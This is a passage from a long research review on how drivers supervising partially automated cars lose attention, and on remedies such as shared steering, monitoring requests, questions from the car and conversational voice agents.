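| Start of steering (median) | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

Both groups looked surprised at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 16 metres. If they had just been slower to notice the object, their surprise should have come later too. This comparison is some of the best evidence for expectation mismatch because it does not rely only on drivers' later explanations.

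The hands-on-wheel requirement made no significant difference to any of this. Drivers who had to hold the wheel began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the others began 1.6 seconds before. Drivers looked surprised two seconds earlier when the object was the dummy car, presumably because it was bigger, but they did not steer significantly sooner.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and acts when the prediction fails. As a driver approaches an object, it grows larger in view, slowly at first and then very fast. A driver in manual control brakes or steers when it grows more than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth and so act later. An earlier simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and others, which they cite, found a similar delay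 when adaptive cruise control failed without warning behind a braking car.

The theory explains late steering better than it explains a failure to steer. About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and a third never touched the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues speculate that these drivers were following the general situation without predicting how quickly they were closing on anything, so they had no prediction that could fail. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These 25 tended to look surprised earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Drivers may crash only when they both believe the car will cope and realise late that something is wrong.

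The trust ratings may also be biased, because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who had just swerved around a garbage bag had good reason to report little trust in the car, and someone who had hit it might have reported high trust to explain the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of cause.

### How far the result reaches

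Victor and colleagues did not stage the event for anyone driving without the automation, so their experiments cannot rule out that the crash was simply too hard to avoid. Later work makes that unlikely. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) repeated the event on a test track after 30 minutes of driving. Some drivers used only adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Others used a simulated Level 3 system that issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the object. Nobody in either group crashed.

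*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis that draws these experiments together, concludes that the type of automation made the difference. Drivers learn from a takeover request that avoiding the object is now their job, while the supervising drivers had to work that out for themselves in about three seconds. The cruise control result is more relevant to Level 2. Those drivers had no takeover request either, but they were already steering. The comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

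The delay also appeared in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study. Drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, when a hands-off Level 2 system was driving than when they drove manually. They did not generally take longer to look at the hazards. They did in one pedestrian event, but that difference may have been due to chance.

The 28% crash rate is uncertain because, with only 76 drivers, the true rate under identical conditions could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The test also differed greatly from ordinary driving, since participants knew they were in a study, had researchers in the car and faced a bag or a balloon. Two of the five who crashed in Experiment 2 said they had decided not to intervene, and some said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous. Drivers would presumably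 take fewer chances with a stationary fire truck on a real highway.

The car's reliability probably raised the crash rate. Apart from the staged lane drift in Experiment 2, it made no errors for half an hour, whereas the cars that AAA tested in Los Angeles traffic made one about every nine minutes. But the drift did not seem to protect the drivers who experienced it, since 31% of them hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered within 15 minutes, or that a steering error teaches drivers little about obstacles. The experiment had only 16 people and no comparison group without the drift, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

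Thirty minutes is also very short compared with the months that owners spend with their cars. Some owners will see enough errors to become wary, but others will drive the same easy commute for weeks without incident, and their trust may grow far more than it could in an afternoon on a test track. So the experiments show that a driver can watch the road, hold the wheel, know the system's limits and still fail to act in time, but not how often this happens in traffic.

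### Assistance that plainly needs a driver

Victor and colleagues see two solutions. Carmakers can build automation that does not depend on the driver at all, or assistance that makes it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. For the second, Victor and colleagues suggest shared control, in which the driver keeps steering along with the car.

Pipkorn and colleagues point out that steering precision matters here. If a car wanders slightly in its lane, the driver has to correct it more often and is likely to trust it less. Low trust was associated with timely responses on the test track, but drivers who trust a system too little may not use it. A carmaker would also find it awkward to sell a car that steers less precisely than it could.

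Another option is to demand more of drivers who seem disengaged. Pipkorn suggests that the car might first ask them to rest their hands on the wheel, then to resist a force the system applies to it, and finally to do some of the steering. This goes further than the reminders in cars now on sale, which a driver can satisfy by nudging the wheel. In support, Pipkorn cites a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and others, in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to take hold of the wheel. They were better at correcting a lane drift that came without warning. Holding the wheel may well help more when the car steers wrongly than when an obstacle appears ahead, because the driver can feel the wheel move.

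Some cars already allow a limited form of shared steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, but Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise interrupt lane centring when the driver does this. In 2024, IIHS published an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems. The owners watched videos from the driver's viewpoint and said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

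On a clear road, owners of the two kinds of system said they were about equally willing to keep driving hands-off. The 40% to 48% gap appeared only when the video showed a pickup truck with a trailer running along the lane line and then weaving across it. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side while passing the truck.

Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so their knowledge of the design doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS suggests that people are reluctant to intervene when they have to switch a system back on after every correction. Drivers could develop this reluctance through habit, without thinking about it.

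However, these are only stated intentions. A weaving trailer is also an obvious hazard that gives the driver time to think, unlike an object that appears three seconds ahead. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but this did not prevent the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people involved, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does. This principle is harder to uphold with Level 2 automation, because the driver remains responsible while doing less and less of the driving.

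The researchers tested 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept a steady 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and the participants helped steer it past slower traffic. Half of the automated drives used shared control, in which the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. The other half used traded control, in which the automation gave way completely once the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and gradually resumed about a second after the driver stopped. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without any warning.

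With shared control, drivers reacted much faster to these errors (by 1.3 standard deviations) and kept a longer minimum time to collision (by about a third of a standard deviation). They also intervened more often and with less force. Time to collision is probably the better guide to safety, because George and colleagues defined a reaction differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they counted it from the first force against the automation, so a driver who was just holding the wheel firmly might have registered as reacting.

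The participants felt about equally responsible in both modes. They tended to report more control, safety and trust with shared control, though the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. High trust was associated with late steering in the Volvo experiments, but a driver who is already steering against the car may be able to trust it without waiting for it to act. Feeling in control was not a reliable sign of readiness either, since people who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

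George and colleagues could not test whether shared steering prevents an expectation mismatch. They warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in every automated drive, each under two minutes long. Participants therefore had no chance to become convinced that it would handle a hazard. A direct test would give drivers at least half an hour of error-free shared steering before putting a garbage bag in the lane.

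## Do questions and requests from the car bring attention back to the road?

A driver can satisfy an attention reminder just by looking at the road or holding the wheel, but several drivers in the Volvo experiments did both and still hit the garbage bag. Some researchers have therefore tried prompts that make the driver think about the road, or that arrive shortly before the driver may have to act.

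A driver who is asked whether the speed limit is still 55 mph has to find a sign or remember the last one, and the answer is some evidence of whether they did. A monitoring request only tells the driver to watch the road because they may soon have to take over. It is quicker than a question, but it doesn't need an answer, so it gives no evidence of what the driver has understood.

Designers also have to decide when the car should prompt the driver. It can ask questions on a fixed schedule, which requires no information about the road and can relieve boredom throughout the drive, but a question will come just before a hazard only by luck. If each question kept the driver alert for ten seconds, one question a minute would cover a sixth of the drive. Alternatively, the car can prompt the driver when it approaches a junction, a crossing or roadworks, but this works only if its map or sensors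 identify the right places.

### Questions on a schedule

Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested scheduled questions in two simulator experiments on partial automation, published in January 2025. Each experiment had 24 participants. In the university's announcement, *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, Shipman describes each prompt as a sound, such as a beep, with a text message that asked the driver a question. The prompts came about once a minute.

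Each participant drove six times, once with and once without a takeover notification under each of three kinds of prompting: questions about the driving, everyday questions and no questions. Participants might be asked whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance (a driving question) or whether they had eaten breakfast (an everyday one). They had to take over at some point in every drive, so the drives without a notification resembled a silent failure.

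In the first experiment, participants could choose to do non-driving tasks. They monitored the road better and took over more promptly when answering questions about driving. Everyday questions helped less, but drivers who answered them still did better than those who received none. Takeover notifications also improved performance.

In the second experiment, Bai and Feng offered another 24 people cash for solving anagrams on a phone. These drivers performed worse in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference.

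Feng attributes both results to workload. Answering a question gives a bored driver something to think about, which would explain why even a question about breakfast helped, though it contains no information about the road. This explanation also fits Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking attention. A driver solving an anagram is already busy, and a question competes with both the anagram and the road.

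But the anagrams were both difficult and paid, so motivation may explain the result as well as workload does. Drivers who earn money by solving anagrams have a reason to give the car's question as little thought as possible, even when they have mental capacity to spare. Bai and Feng recognise both influences, but their experiments cannot separate them. Doing so would require comparing paid and unpaid drivers on the same anagrams, and hard and easy tasks at the same rate of pay. Waiting for a pause in the task might help if drivers are overloaded, but better timing won't help much if the problem is motivation.

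Either way, the questions failed with the drivers who most needed them. They may also be easy to answer without looking. "Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?" needs only a yes or a no, and yes is usually right because the limit stays the same on most stretches of highway. Bainbridge's plant operators could similarly fill in their written logs without noticing the numbers they wrote.

### Questions about the road and questions about January

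Bai and Feng call earlier findings on such prompts inconsistent. Their own result conflicts with a 2023 paper, *Boring but Demanding*, in which Mishler and Chen found that unrelated questions helped but questions about the road did not.

Mishler and Chen had 117 students watch a 45-minute driving video that simulated Level 2 automation. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and the students pressed the space bar whenever one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 cars did. One group also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another group answered eight about the road, such as one about the speed limit, and a control group answered none.

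The vigilance decrement appeared in every group. Across all participants, detection fell from 98.7% of hazards in the first quarter of the drive to 93.4% in the third, and responses slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds by the end. Over the whole drive, the group asked general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other two groups. Out of 68 hazards, that means missing one or two rather than nearly four. The questions did not affect how quickly people responded.

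Mishler and Chen think that both kinds of question made the drive less boring, but that questions about the road also occupied the eyes, which participants needed to spot hazards. This would cancel out the benefit. However, the researchers never asked a question while a hazard was present, and eight questions take up very little of 45 minutes, so any visual distraction must have continued after the questions ended. Participants who expected to be asked about signs may have kept checking the right-hand side of the road, where all the answers were, while the hazards came from the opposite lane.

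The two studies also differed in what else participants could look at. Mishler and Chen's participants had no phone and only the video to watch, so a question about the road could not draw them away from anything. Bai and Feng's participants could be looking at something else, and a question about the traffic gave them a reason to look up. Driving questions may therefore help mainly by interrupting a distraction, and do little for a driver who is already watching. An experiment that gave both kinds of question to drivers with and without a phone could test this.

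Earlier research, mostly on manual driving or laboratory tasks, seems less contradictory when grouped by what people had to do. Mishler and Chen point out that the extra tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional, such as a short voice task every 15 minutes in simulated truck driving. Those that made vigilance worse tended to be continuous and to place demands on memory. The anagrams in Bai and Feng's second experiment have more in common with the harmful tasks, and a question once a minute was evidently too little to offset them. Open-ended dialogue with a voice agent could help or harm vigilance, depending on how much thought it takes.

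### A request before the crossing

Monitoring requests have mostly been used for conditional automation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested such requests on 41 people in a fixed-base simulator in Munich and analysed the driving of 38. The participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove through towns at 50 km/h (31 mph). As the car approached a zebra crossing, it asked them to watch the road, which in effect turned Level 3 automation into Level 2 for a few seconds.

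| Time before the crossing | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds (167 metres) | A gong sounds, a voice says "Please monitor" and an eye icon appears. The car keeps driving itself. |
| 6 seconds (83 metres) | If there are pedestrians, the first starts walking, hidden by a bus stop or a parked truck. |
| 5 seconds (69 metres) | The pedestrian comes into view. The car beeps twice, says "Please take-over" and switches the automation off. |
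| 0 seconds | The car reaches the crossing. If nobody was there, the monitoring request ends once the car has passed. |

Each 14-minute drive had five crossings, and pedestrians appeared at two of them. Every participant also did a comparison drive in which the car gave the takeover request but no monitoring request. Half did this drive first.

| Average per driver | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
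|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 1.85 seconds after the monitoring request | 1.76 seconds after the takeover request |
| Hand on the wheel | 0.38 seconds before the takeover request | 2.64 seconds after it |
| Start of braking | 1.86 seconds after the takeover request | 2.30 seconds after it |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 seconds | 2.56 seconds |

Drivers began braking 0.44 seconds sooner with the monitoring request. Lu and colleagues calculate that, at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, braking for that much longer cuts the car's speed by another 13 km/h, which could matter a great deal to a pedestrian.

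The gain is still small relative to the difference in preparation. With the monitoring request, drivers were already looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases when the takeover request came, compared with 15 of 67 without it, and they had a hand on the wheel three seconds sooner. Yet they took nearly two seconds to brake after the pedestrian appeared, less than half a second faster than drivers who first had to look up from a game. Already looking at the road evidently saved drivers only part of the time they needed to recognise the situation and decide to brake.

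The monitoring requests caused few side effects. When there were no pedestrians, drivers braked only once in 114 approaches. Between crossings they looked at the road about 17% of the time with either system, so expecting a request did not make them noticeably more or less watchful. They reported less workload and more trust with the requests, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred them.

### How much comes from warning earlier?

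The monitoring request gave drivers seven more seconds of notice, so part of its benefit may come from the earlier signal. To separate the effect of timing from that of the request itself, Lu and colleagues would have needed another drive with a takeover request 12 seconds before the crossing.

On a real street, a car often could not give a takeover request that early. Its cameras cannot detect a pedestrian behind a truck, but it can locate the crossing on a map. In that case, a monitoring request based on the map would be useful even if its only benefit came from alerting the driver earlier.

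Whether a request brings attention back to the road matters more when the request depends on sensors. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator with automation they had to monitor only on request. Another 16 drove the same route manually. The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h (75 mph) and issued a monitoring request six seconds before an uncertain situation, such as a person standing by a broken-down car. In two of six such situations, the hazard moved into the lane two seconds after the request, leaving the driver four seconds to react. The car never issued a takeover request.

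The drivers who intervened did so an average of 2.11 seconds after the hazard began to move. Gold and colleagues had expected, based on their earlier experiments, that drivers who received a takeover request without a period of monitoring would take about 2.5 seconds. The two seconds of watching therefore saved about 0.4 seconds but required two extra seconds of sensor range. Manual drivers reacted faster still, after 1.70 seconds.

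As a rough comparison, a driver told to take over at six seconds who needed 2.5 seconds to respond would act 3.5 seconds before reaching the hazard, whereas the monitoring drivers acted about 1.9 seconds before. Taking over early would have been safer in the two situations that turned dangerous but needless in the other four. With a monitoring request, drivers have a smaller safety margin but don't have to take control in every uncertain situation.

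### When no takeover request follows

A monitoring request should be most valuable when the car then fails to detect the hazard, because the driver is already watching. Lu and colleagues tested this in a final drive. The first two crossings were empty. At the third, the car issued a monitoring request and pedestrians walked out seven seconds later, but the car did not issue a takeover request.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though they were watching the road and had their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request, although the researchers had told every driver that the car would issue one only if it detected the danger. With so few drivers, the true crash rate could be from about 2% to 21%.

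The other 35 drivers braked late, starting 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82 seconds at the second takeover request of the earlier drive. Their minimum time to collision was 1.98 seconds, compared with 2.91. They did no better than the drivers who had looked up from a game without a monitoring request, who braked after 2.30 seconds and had a minimum time to collision of 2.56 seconds. Some of the difference in time to collision may be due to the car, which slowed slightly whenever a takeover request switched the automation off.

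For those few seconds, the participants were like Level 2 drivers whose car fails without warning. Their errors resemble the expectation mismatch in the Volvo experiments, but drivers in Lu's experiment were probably waiting for a signal more than for the car to brake. The car had issued a takeover request for every earlier pedestrian, so the drivers may have learned to respond to the beep instead of the person.

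In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers had no takeover request to wait for and failed to act even more often. Those who monitored with their eyes alone did nothing in 10 of 33 dangerous situations (30%), compared with 2 of 20 (10%) for those with their hands on the wheel. This difference could be due to chance. The researchers grouped drivers by what they did, not by what they had been told to do, so more cautious people may have chosen to hold the wheel. All the manual drivers changed lanes.

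Some drivers may have done nothing because they judged that no action was necessary. The person stopped a metre into the lane, and the car would have passed a few centimetres away. But some drivers said they had expected the automation to handle the situation. A monitoring request can therefore bring a driver's eyes back to the road without making it clear who is supposed to act.

### Requests that lead to nothing

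Most monitoring requests on real streets would be needless, because most crossings are empty or the car responds correctly to whoever is there. Suppose a commuter passes 20 crossings a day on 250 working days a year, and the car fails at one of those 5,000 crossings. If it issued a request at every crossing, 4,999 of the requests would be needless.

People tend to respond less to warnings after false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In work Breznitz published in 1984, people received a three-minute warning of an electric shock and could pay to weaken the shock by pressing a pedal. After the experimenter called off a shock, fewer people pressed the pedal at the next warning, and those who did pressed it later and less often. A warning that proved true made people take precautions again.

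Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, looked for the same pattern in Lu's simulator experiment. They examined video of 37 of the participants and rated how far each had prepared in the seven seconds after a request. Preparation included putting down the tablet, freeing a hand or touching the wheel, and moving a foot towards the brake or holding it over the pedal.

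Every driver looked up at every request, starting after 0.7 seconds on average. (Lu's eye tracker gave a later figure, presumably because it timed when the gaze reached the road rather than when it began to move.) When drivers moved their hands or feet, their hands began to move after 2.1 seconds and their feet after 3.2.

Drivers prepared more often when earlier requests had been followed by a takeover. At the third crossing, all the drivers who had already had two takeovers prepared their hands and feet. Among those whose first two requests had not led to a takeover, three of six prepared their hands and none of four prepared their feet. Only three or four people had both two takeovers and usable video, so these figures suggest the direction of an effect but not its size.

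Drivers may also have started to look up more perfunctorily. After one or two needless requests, a few kept playing the game for a moment before looking up. Others glanced at the road and went back to the game before the request had ended. These changes don't show up when any glance, however short, is counted as compliance.

Preparation seems to help drivers brake sooner. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot over the brake pedal started braking after 1.2 seconds, while those whose feet were far from the pedals took 2.0 seconds. A foot over the pedal has less distance to travel, but drivers who keep one there may also be watching the road more closely.

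The experiment probably understates how far compliance would fall in ordinary use. No participant received more than two needless requests in a row. Participants also expected a takeover at some point in the session, so each empty crossing may have convinced them that the takeover was getting closer. A commuter would instead have more reason after each empty crossing to expect the next one to be empty.

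However, drivers may forgive a needless request if they can see why it was made. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lees and Lee, in which drivers kept responding to collision alarms that were unnecessary but understandable, and responded less to alarms with no visible cause. An empty zebra crossing is at least a visible reason, so drivers would probably stop cooperating sooner if they got unexplained requests on an open road.

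### Combining the driver's gaze with the road ahead

A car that prompts drivers less often annoys them less and gives them fewer chances to learn to ignore it, but it may also leave out a prompt they needed. To reduce both unnecessary and missed prompts, the car needs better information about when a prompt is necessary. It can get some of that information from the driver's gaze and some from the road ahead.

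*Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, a pilot study by Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski presented in 2019, compared an alert system that used both gaze and road context with one that used gaze alone. Seven participants each did two 15-minute highway drives with Level 2 automation in a simulator while doing simple tasks on an iPad. An experimenter watched them and triggered the alerts by hand.

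| | Gaze and road context | Gaze alone |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | No look at the road of at least 3 seconds within a 30-second period, or an event that needs a takeover | 7 seconds of inattention |
| First alert | Chime, spoken description of the situation and seat vibration | Flashing yellow light |
| Stronger alerts | Flashing red light, seat vibration and a spoken instruction to take control | Red light and vibration after 5 more seconds, then a tone and a compulsory takeover after another 5 |
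| Other information | A head-up display describes the coming event and what the car will do | None |

The spoken alerts were specific. One warned of an entrance ramp ahead and told the driver to scan for traffic. In the seconds before a takeover, participants spent 77% of the time looking at the road with the context system and 58% with gaze alone. They also rated their awareness of events before the takeover higher with the context system (6.5 against 4.8) and trusted it more. Their workload was about the same.

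But while the automation was driving, they looked away from the road more with the context system (60% of the time against 52%). That system allowed drivers to look away for up to 27 seconds in every 30 without an alert, while the gaze-only system reacted after seven seconds. Pradhan and colleagues also suggest that participants felt safer looking away because they trusted the system to announce what was coming. That may be efficient if the system announces every hazard, but if it misses one, a driver relying on announcements is worse off than one who has been watching the road.

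The pilot cannot show that context caused the better results. The two systems differed in their time limits, their signals and the information they displayed, so the speech or the head-up display could explain the difference. Awareness ratings would also rise if participants only remembered that the car had told them about an event. The statistical tests treated dozens of answers from the same seven people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A fairer comparison would use the same signals and time limits in both systems and vary only whether road conditions determine when the signals are triggered.

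*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that comparison, although the system it tested took over the driving instead of prompting the driver. In a desktop simulator, 91 students drove for under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. For some, the car took control and slowed down whenever they looked away for too long. For others, it did so only if it also predicted that they were about to leave the road or hit something.

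When the system also considered the road in deciding whether to take over, the time under automated control fell from 56% of the drive to 17%. Among drivers who could see when the backup was active, those whose system considered the road were also much more satisfied. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that considering the road reduced needless interventions without making driving less safe. They base this mainly on the findings that drivers strayed off the road no more often and felt no less safe.

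The collision counts were less favourable to the context version. Drivers were due to meet two stationary obstacles, and they had 33 collisions in 50 possible encounters with the context version, compared with 12 in 52 with the version that used gaze alone. The three collisions in which a driver made no visible attempt to avoid the obstacle all happened with the context version. Cabrall and colleagues attribute most of the other collisions to faults in the simulation or to drivers who tried to steer clear but could not get control back from the car. The gaze-only version also slowed people so much that some may never have reached the second obstacle. These problems make the counts a poor measure of how dangerous either version would be on a road, but the counts also give little support to the claim that the car could intervene less without reducing safety.

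## Does talking keep a supervising driver attentive?

Talking could make a driver's supervision either better or worse. A driver can answer a yes-or-no question from the car in a second and then go back to daydreaming, while describing the road aloud or holding a conversation takes longer and is harder to do without thinking. But this longer talk also uses some of the mental capacity that the driver needs to spot a hazard.

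Researchers have studied two main kinds of talk. In driver commentary, drivers say aloud what they see, expect and intend. With a conversational agent, they talk to a software voice that starts the conversation and replies. Experiments on commentary have mostly measured how well people spot hazards, while experiments on agents have mostly measured how sleepy people feel. This difference is one reason commentary can look harmful and agents helpful.

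### Commentary as instructors teach it

Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, describe commentary as a driver's continuous account of what they are doing, what they can see, what might happen and what they will do about it. Instructors use it to train advanced drivers and the emergency services, and New Zealand has required new drivers to give one in their full licence test. On a town street, a driver might say, "Slowing to twenty-five. Bus at the stop with its indicator on. It could pull out, and someone could walk out in front of it. I'm staying back, foot over the brake."

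Commentary might help because drivers have to keep searching the road for things to mention and predict what each one will do. Stating an intention might also help supervising drivers in particular. In the Volvo experiments, many drivers saw the garbage bag but relied on the car to avoid it. A driver who says "I'll steer around that" has at least decided not to leave it to the car. These are reasons to test commentary, but they don't show that it works.

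Talking might hurt because finding words and judging hazards both take mental effort. People who do two tasks at once usually do at least one of them worse, especially when both need the same limited capacity. A driver who is still talking about a bus may be slower to react to a child on the other side of the road.

Learning to give a commentary might improve how drivers search the road afterwards, even if speaking distracts them at the time.

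### Training drivers, then testing them without commentary

*Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* (Isler, Starkey and Williamson, 2009) is a laboratory study of 24 New Zealanders aged 18 or 19 and eight older, more experienced drivers. The drivers watched traffic videos, with no automation involved. Whenever they saw a hazard that would require them to act, they clicked a mouse and named the hazard. They also used the mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square, as a substitute for steering.

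Eight of the young drivers then practised giving a running commentary on 12 more clips. The other 16 watched either the same clips in silence or television commercials. Everyone then repeated the original task with new clips, without giving a commentary.

The trained young drivers found 77.2% of the 23 hazards in the new clips (about 18), and the untrained ones found 62.5% (about 14). Before training, the two groups had scored 73.1% and 76.3% respectively. Most of the difference therefore came from a fall in the untrained group's score, presumably because the new clips were harder. The experienced drivers' score also fell, from 87.5% to 75.0%, although they were trained too. Isler and colleagues assume that the training could not have harmed them, but had no untrained group of experienced drivers to check this against.

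It is less clear whether training made the young drivers respond faster, because the paper gives their average response time after training as 7.66 seconds in one comparison and 6.83 seconds in another.

Young and colleagues cite a 2010 simulator experiment by Crundall and others in which commentary training also helped. Learner drivers who received it had fewer crashes and braked sooner for hazards than those who did not.

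However, Young and colleagues point out that control groups in this research have usually watched videos without being given a task. The trained drivers may have done better because they had been actively looking for hazards, whether or not the commentary helped.

The researchers recruited 48 licensed British drivers, with an average age of 20, and showed them a 30-minute driving video. Half heard an expert's commentary and half watched with the sound off, but all of them pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard, so that everyone had something to do. They then watched three sets of clips. Each set lasted about seven minutes and contained ten hazards. Half of each group gave their own commentary during the first two sets, and everyone was silent for the third.

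| Results in the first two sets | Silent during the clips | Giving a commentary during the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard the expert | Baseline | No loss of speed or accuracy |
| Had heard the expert | Found more hazards in the first set only, and responded no faster | Found fewer hazards and responded about 0.4 seconds later |

In the third set, the four groups were about equally fast and accurate. Hearing or practising commentary had no lasting advantage over simply looking for hazards. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so a modest one remains possible. Young and colleagues conclude that actively watching the road is what matters, which people can do in silence.

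### Speaking while watching for hazards

Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, had already found in two experiments that people responded to hazards later while giving a commentary. In the second experiment, they tried a shorter, clipped style to make speaking less demanding, but people using either style found fewer hazards and responded more slowly than people who were silent.

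The speakers moved their eyes more often and looked at each point for less time. But they looked at the hazards as soon as the silent group did, so the delay came after they had looked.

In Young and colleagues' 2017 experiment, people who had heard the expert were still slower in their second set of clips, which suggests that a little practice does not solve the problem. At 65 mph, a car travels about 12 metres in the 0.4 seconds they lost.

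It is less clear why people who had not heard the expert could talk without responding to hazards more slowly. Young and colleagues suspect that they described what they saw but made fewer predictions. Their eye movements changed in the same way as the trained speakers', which suggests that they talked roughly as much. Crundall and Underwood, whom Young and colleagues cite, also found in an earlier experiment that people could say what they were looking at without responding any later.

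If this explanation is right, predicting what might happen may be both the most useful part of commentary and the part that slows people down. But the untrained speakers were also told to say what might happen, and the researchers did not analyse recordings to see whether they did. The groups were also very small, with only nine people in the trained speaking group for this analysis.

### What this means for assisted driving

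None of these experiments included automation, so they did not test whether commentary keeps a supervising driver attentive. Think-aloud studies, in which drivers voice their thoughts for researchers to record, do not test this either unless they compare drivers' attention with and without the speech. The question therefore remains open.

The video tests resemble supervision in that Young and colleagues' participants had nothing to steer. But a hazard appeared about every 40 seconds, and each set of clips lasted only seven minutes, so participants had little time to become bored. On a quiet highway, an hour of doing nothing might reduce a driver's attention more than talking would. Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when demand is low would predict this.

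Supervising drivers may also find it harder to compensate for the effort of talking. Young and colleagues suggest that a driver giving a commentary on a real road might slow down or stop talking when traffic becomes demanding. But in assisted driving, the car holds its set speed unless the driver changes it.

A useful experiment would repeat the Volvo test with some drivers silent and others giving a commentary. It should also include drivers who comment for only a minute or two at a time, since few commuters would keep up a continuous commentary every day.

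### Two minutes with a language model

A voice agent can ask for that kind of occasional commentary. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, the Level 3 test-track study presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, an agent called Zoe asked drivers to describe their surroundings. It asked, for example, "What can you see around us?" and whether the driver had noticed any wildlife. Zoe used OpenAI's GPT-4 to respond in real time. Its instructions were to pause if the driver seemed busy and to remind the driver that the road came first.

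The 40 participants, whose average age was 56.8, each sat at the wheel of a prototype Renault Zoe on a closed track in Australia. The car drove itself at up to 50 km/h (31 mph), and a safety driver sat alongside. Twenty-five participants talked to the agent during the drive and 15 did not.

| Part of the 50-minute drive | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the drive | First sleepiness rating |
| First 30 minutes | Participants watched short documentaries and had three takeover requests |
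| Laps 1–4, three minutes each | The car repeated the same circuit, and participants had nothing to do |
| Start of lap 5 | Second sleepiness rating |
| Lap 6 | The agent group had a 120-second conversation; the control group had none |
| Start of lap 7 | Third sleepiness rating |
| During lap 7 | Final takeover request |

Average sleepiness for all participants rose from 3.15 on the nine-point Karolinska scale before the drive to 4.29 at the start of lap 5. Ratings then fell in the agent group but not in the control group, and the two groups differed significantly only at the third rating. Even 4.29 is on the alert side of the scale's midpoint, so the experiment tested the agent mainly on people who were mildly tired rather than struggling to stay awake.

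The researchers also examined video of 37 participants, recording which behaviours occurred but not counting them. Before the conversation, many yawned, blinked slowly or fidgeted. During and after it, the agent group fidgeted less and looked around more. Some smiled or joked with the agent, though some still yawned. One driver touched the wheel when the voice started, apparently mistaking it for a takeover request.

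In interviews, nearly everyone, including control participants who tried the agent after the drive, said it was useful for waking drivers up. They disagreed about whether they would want it in their own cars. Some wanted only brief safety prompts, while others wanted music and games, or company. One participant called the conversation alerting but "really boring". Some found it distracting, especially those who had not become sleepier during the drive.

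A control participant worried that asking drivers what they could see might make them take their eyes off the road to look around. That would matter more at Level 2 than at Level 3.

The control group had two more minutes of silence instead of a conversation, so the experiment cannot show that conversation itself made the difference. A song or a few words from the safety driver might have worked as well. Everyone had also watched an introductory video saying the study was about a digital agent that might start a conversation. Participants who talked to the agent may have felt they ought to report being more awake, particularly because they gave their ratings aloud to the safety driver.

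The control group had only 15 people, so a few unusual ratings could also have changed the comparison. Some of the published details about the groups are inconsistent. For example, the reported overall average age of 56.8 is higher than the average for either group, 53 and 55.2. The safety driver's presence may also have affected all the participants, since they knew someone else could take over if they failed to.

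The paper's most important gap for road safety is that it does not report how participants responded to the final takeover request. It shows that they felt less sleepy after talking, but not that they were better prepared to drive.

### Longer conversations in simulators

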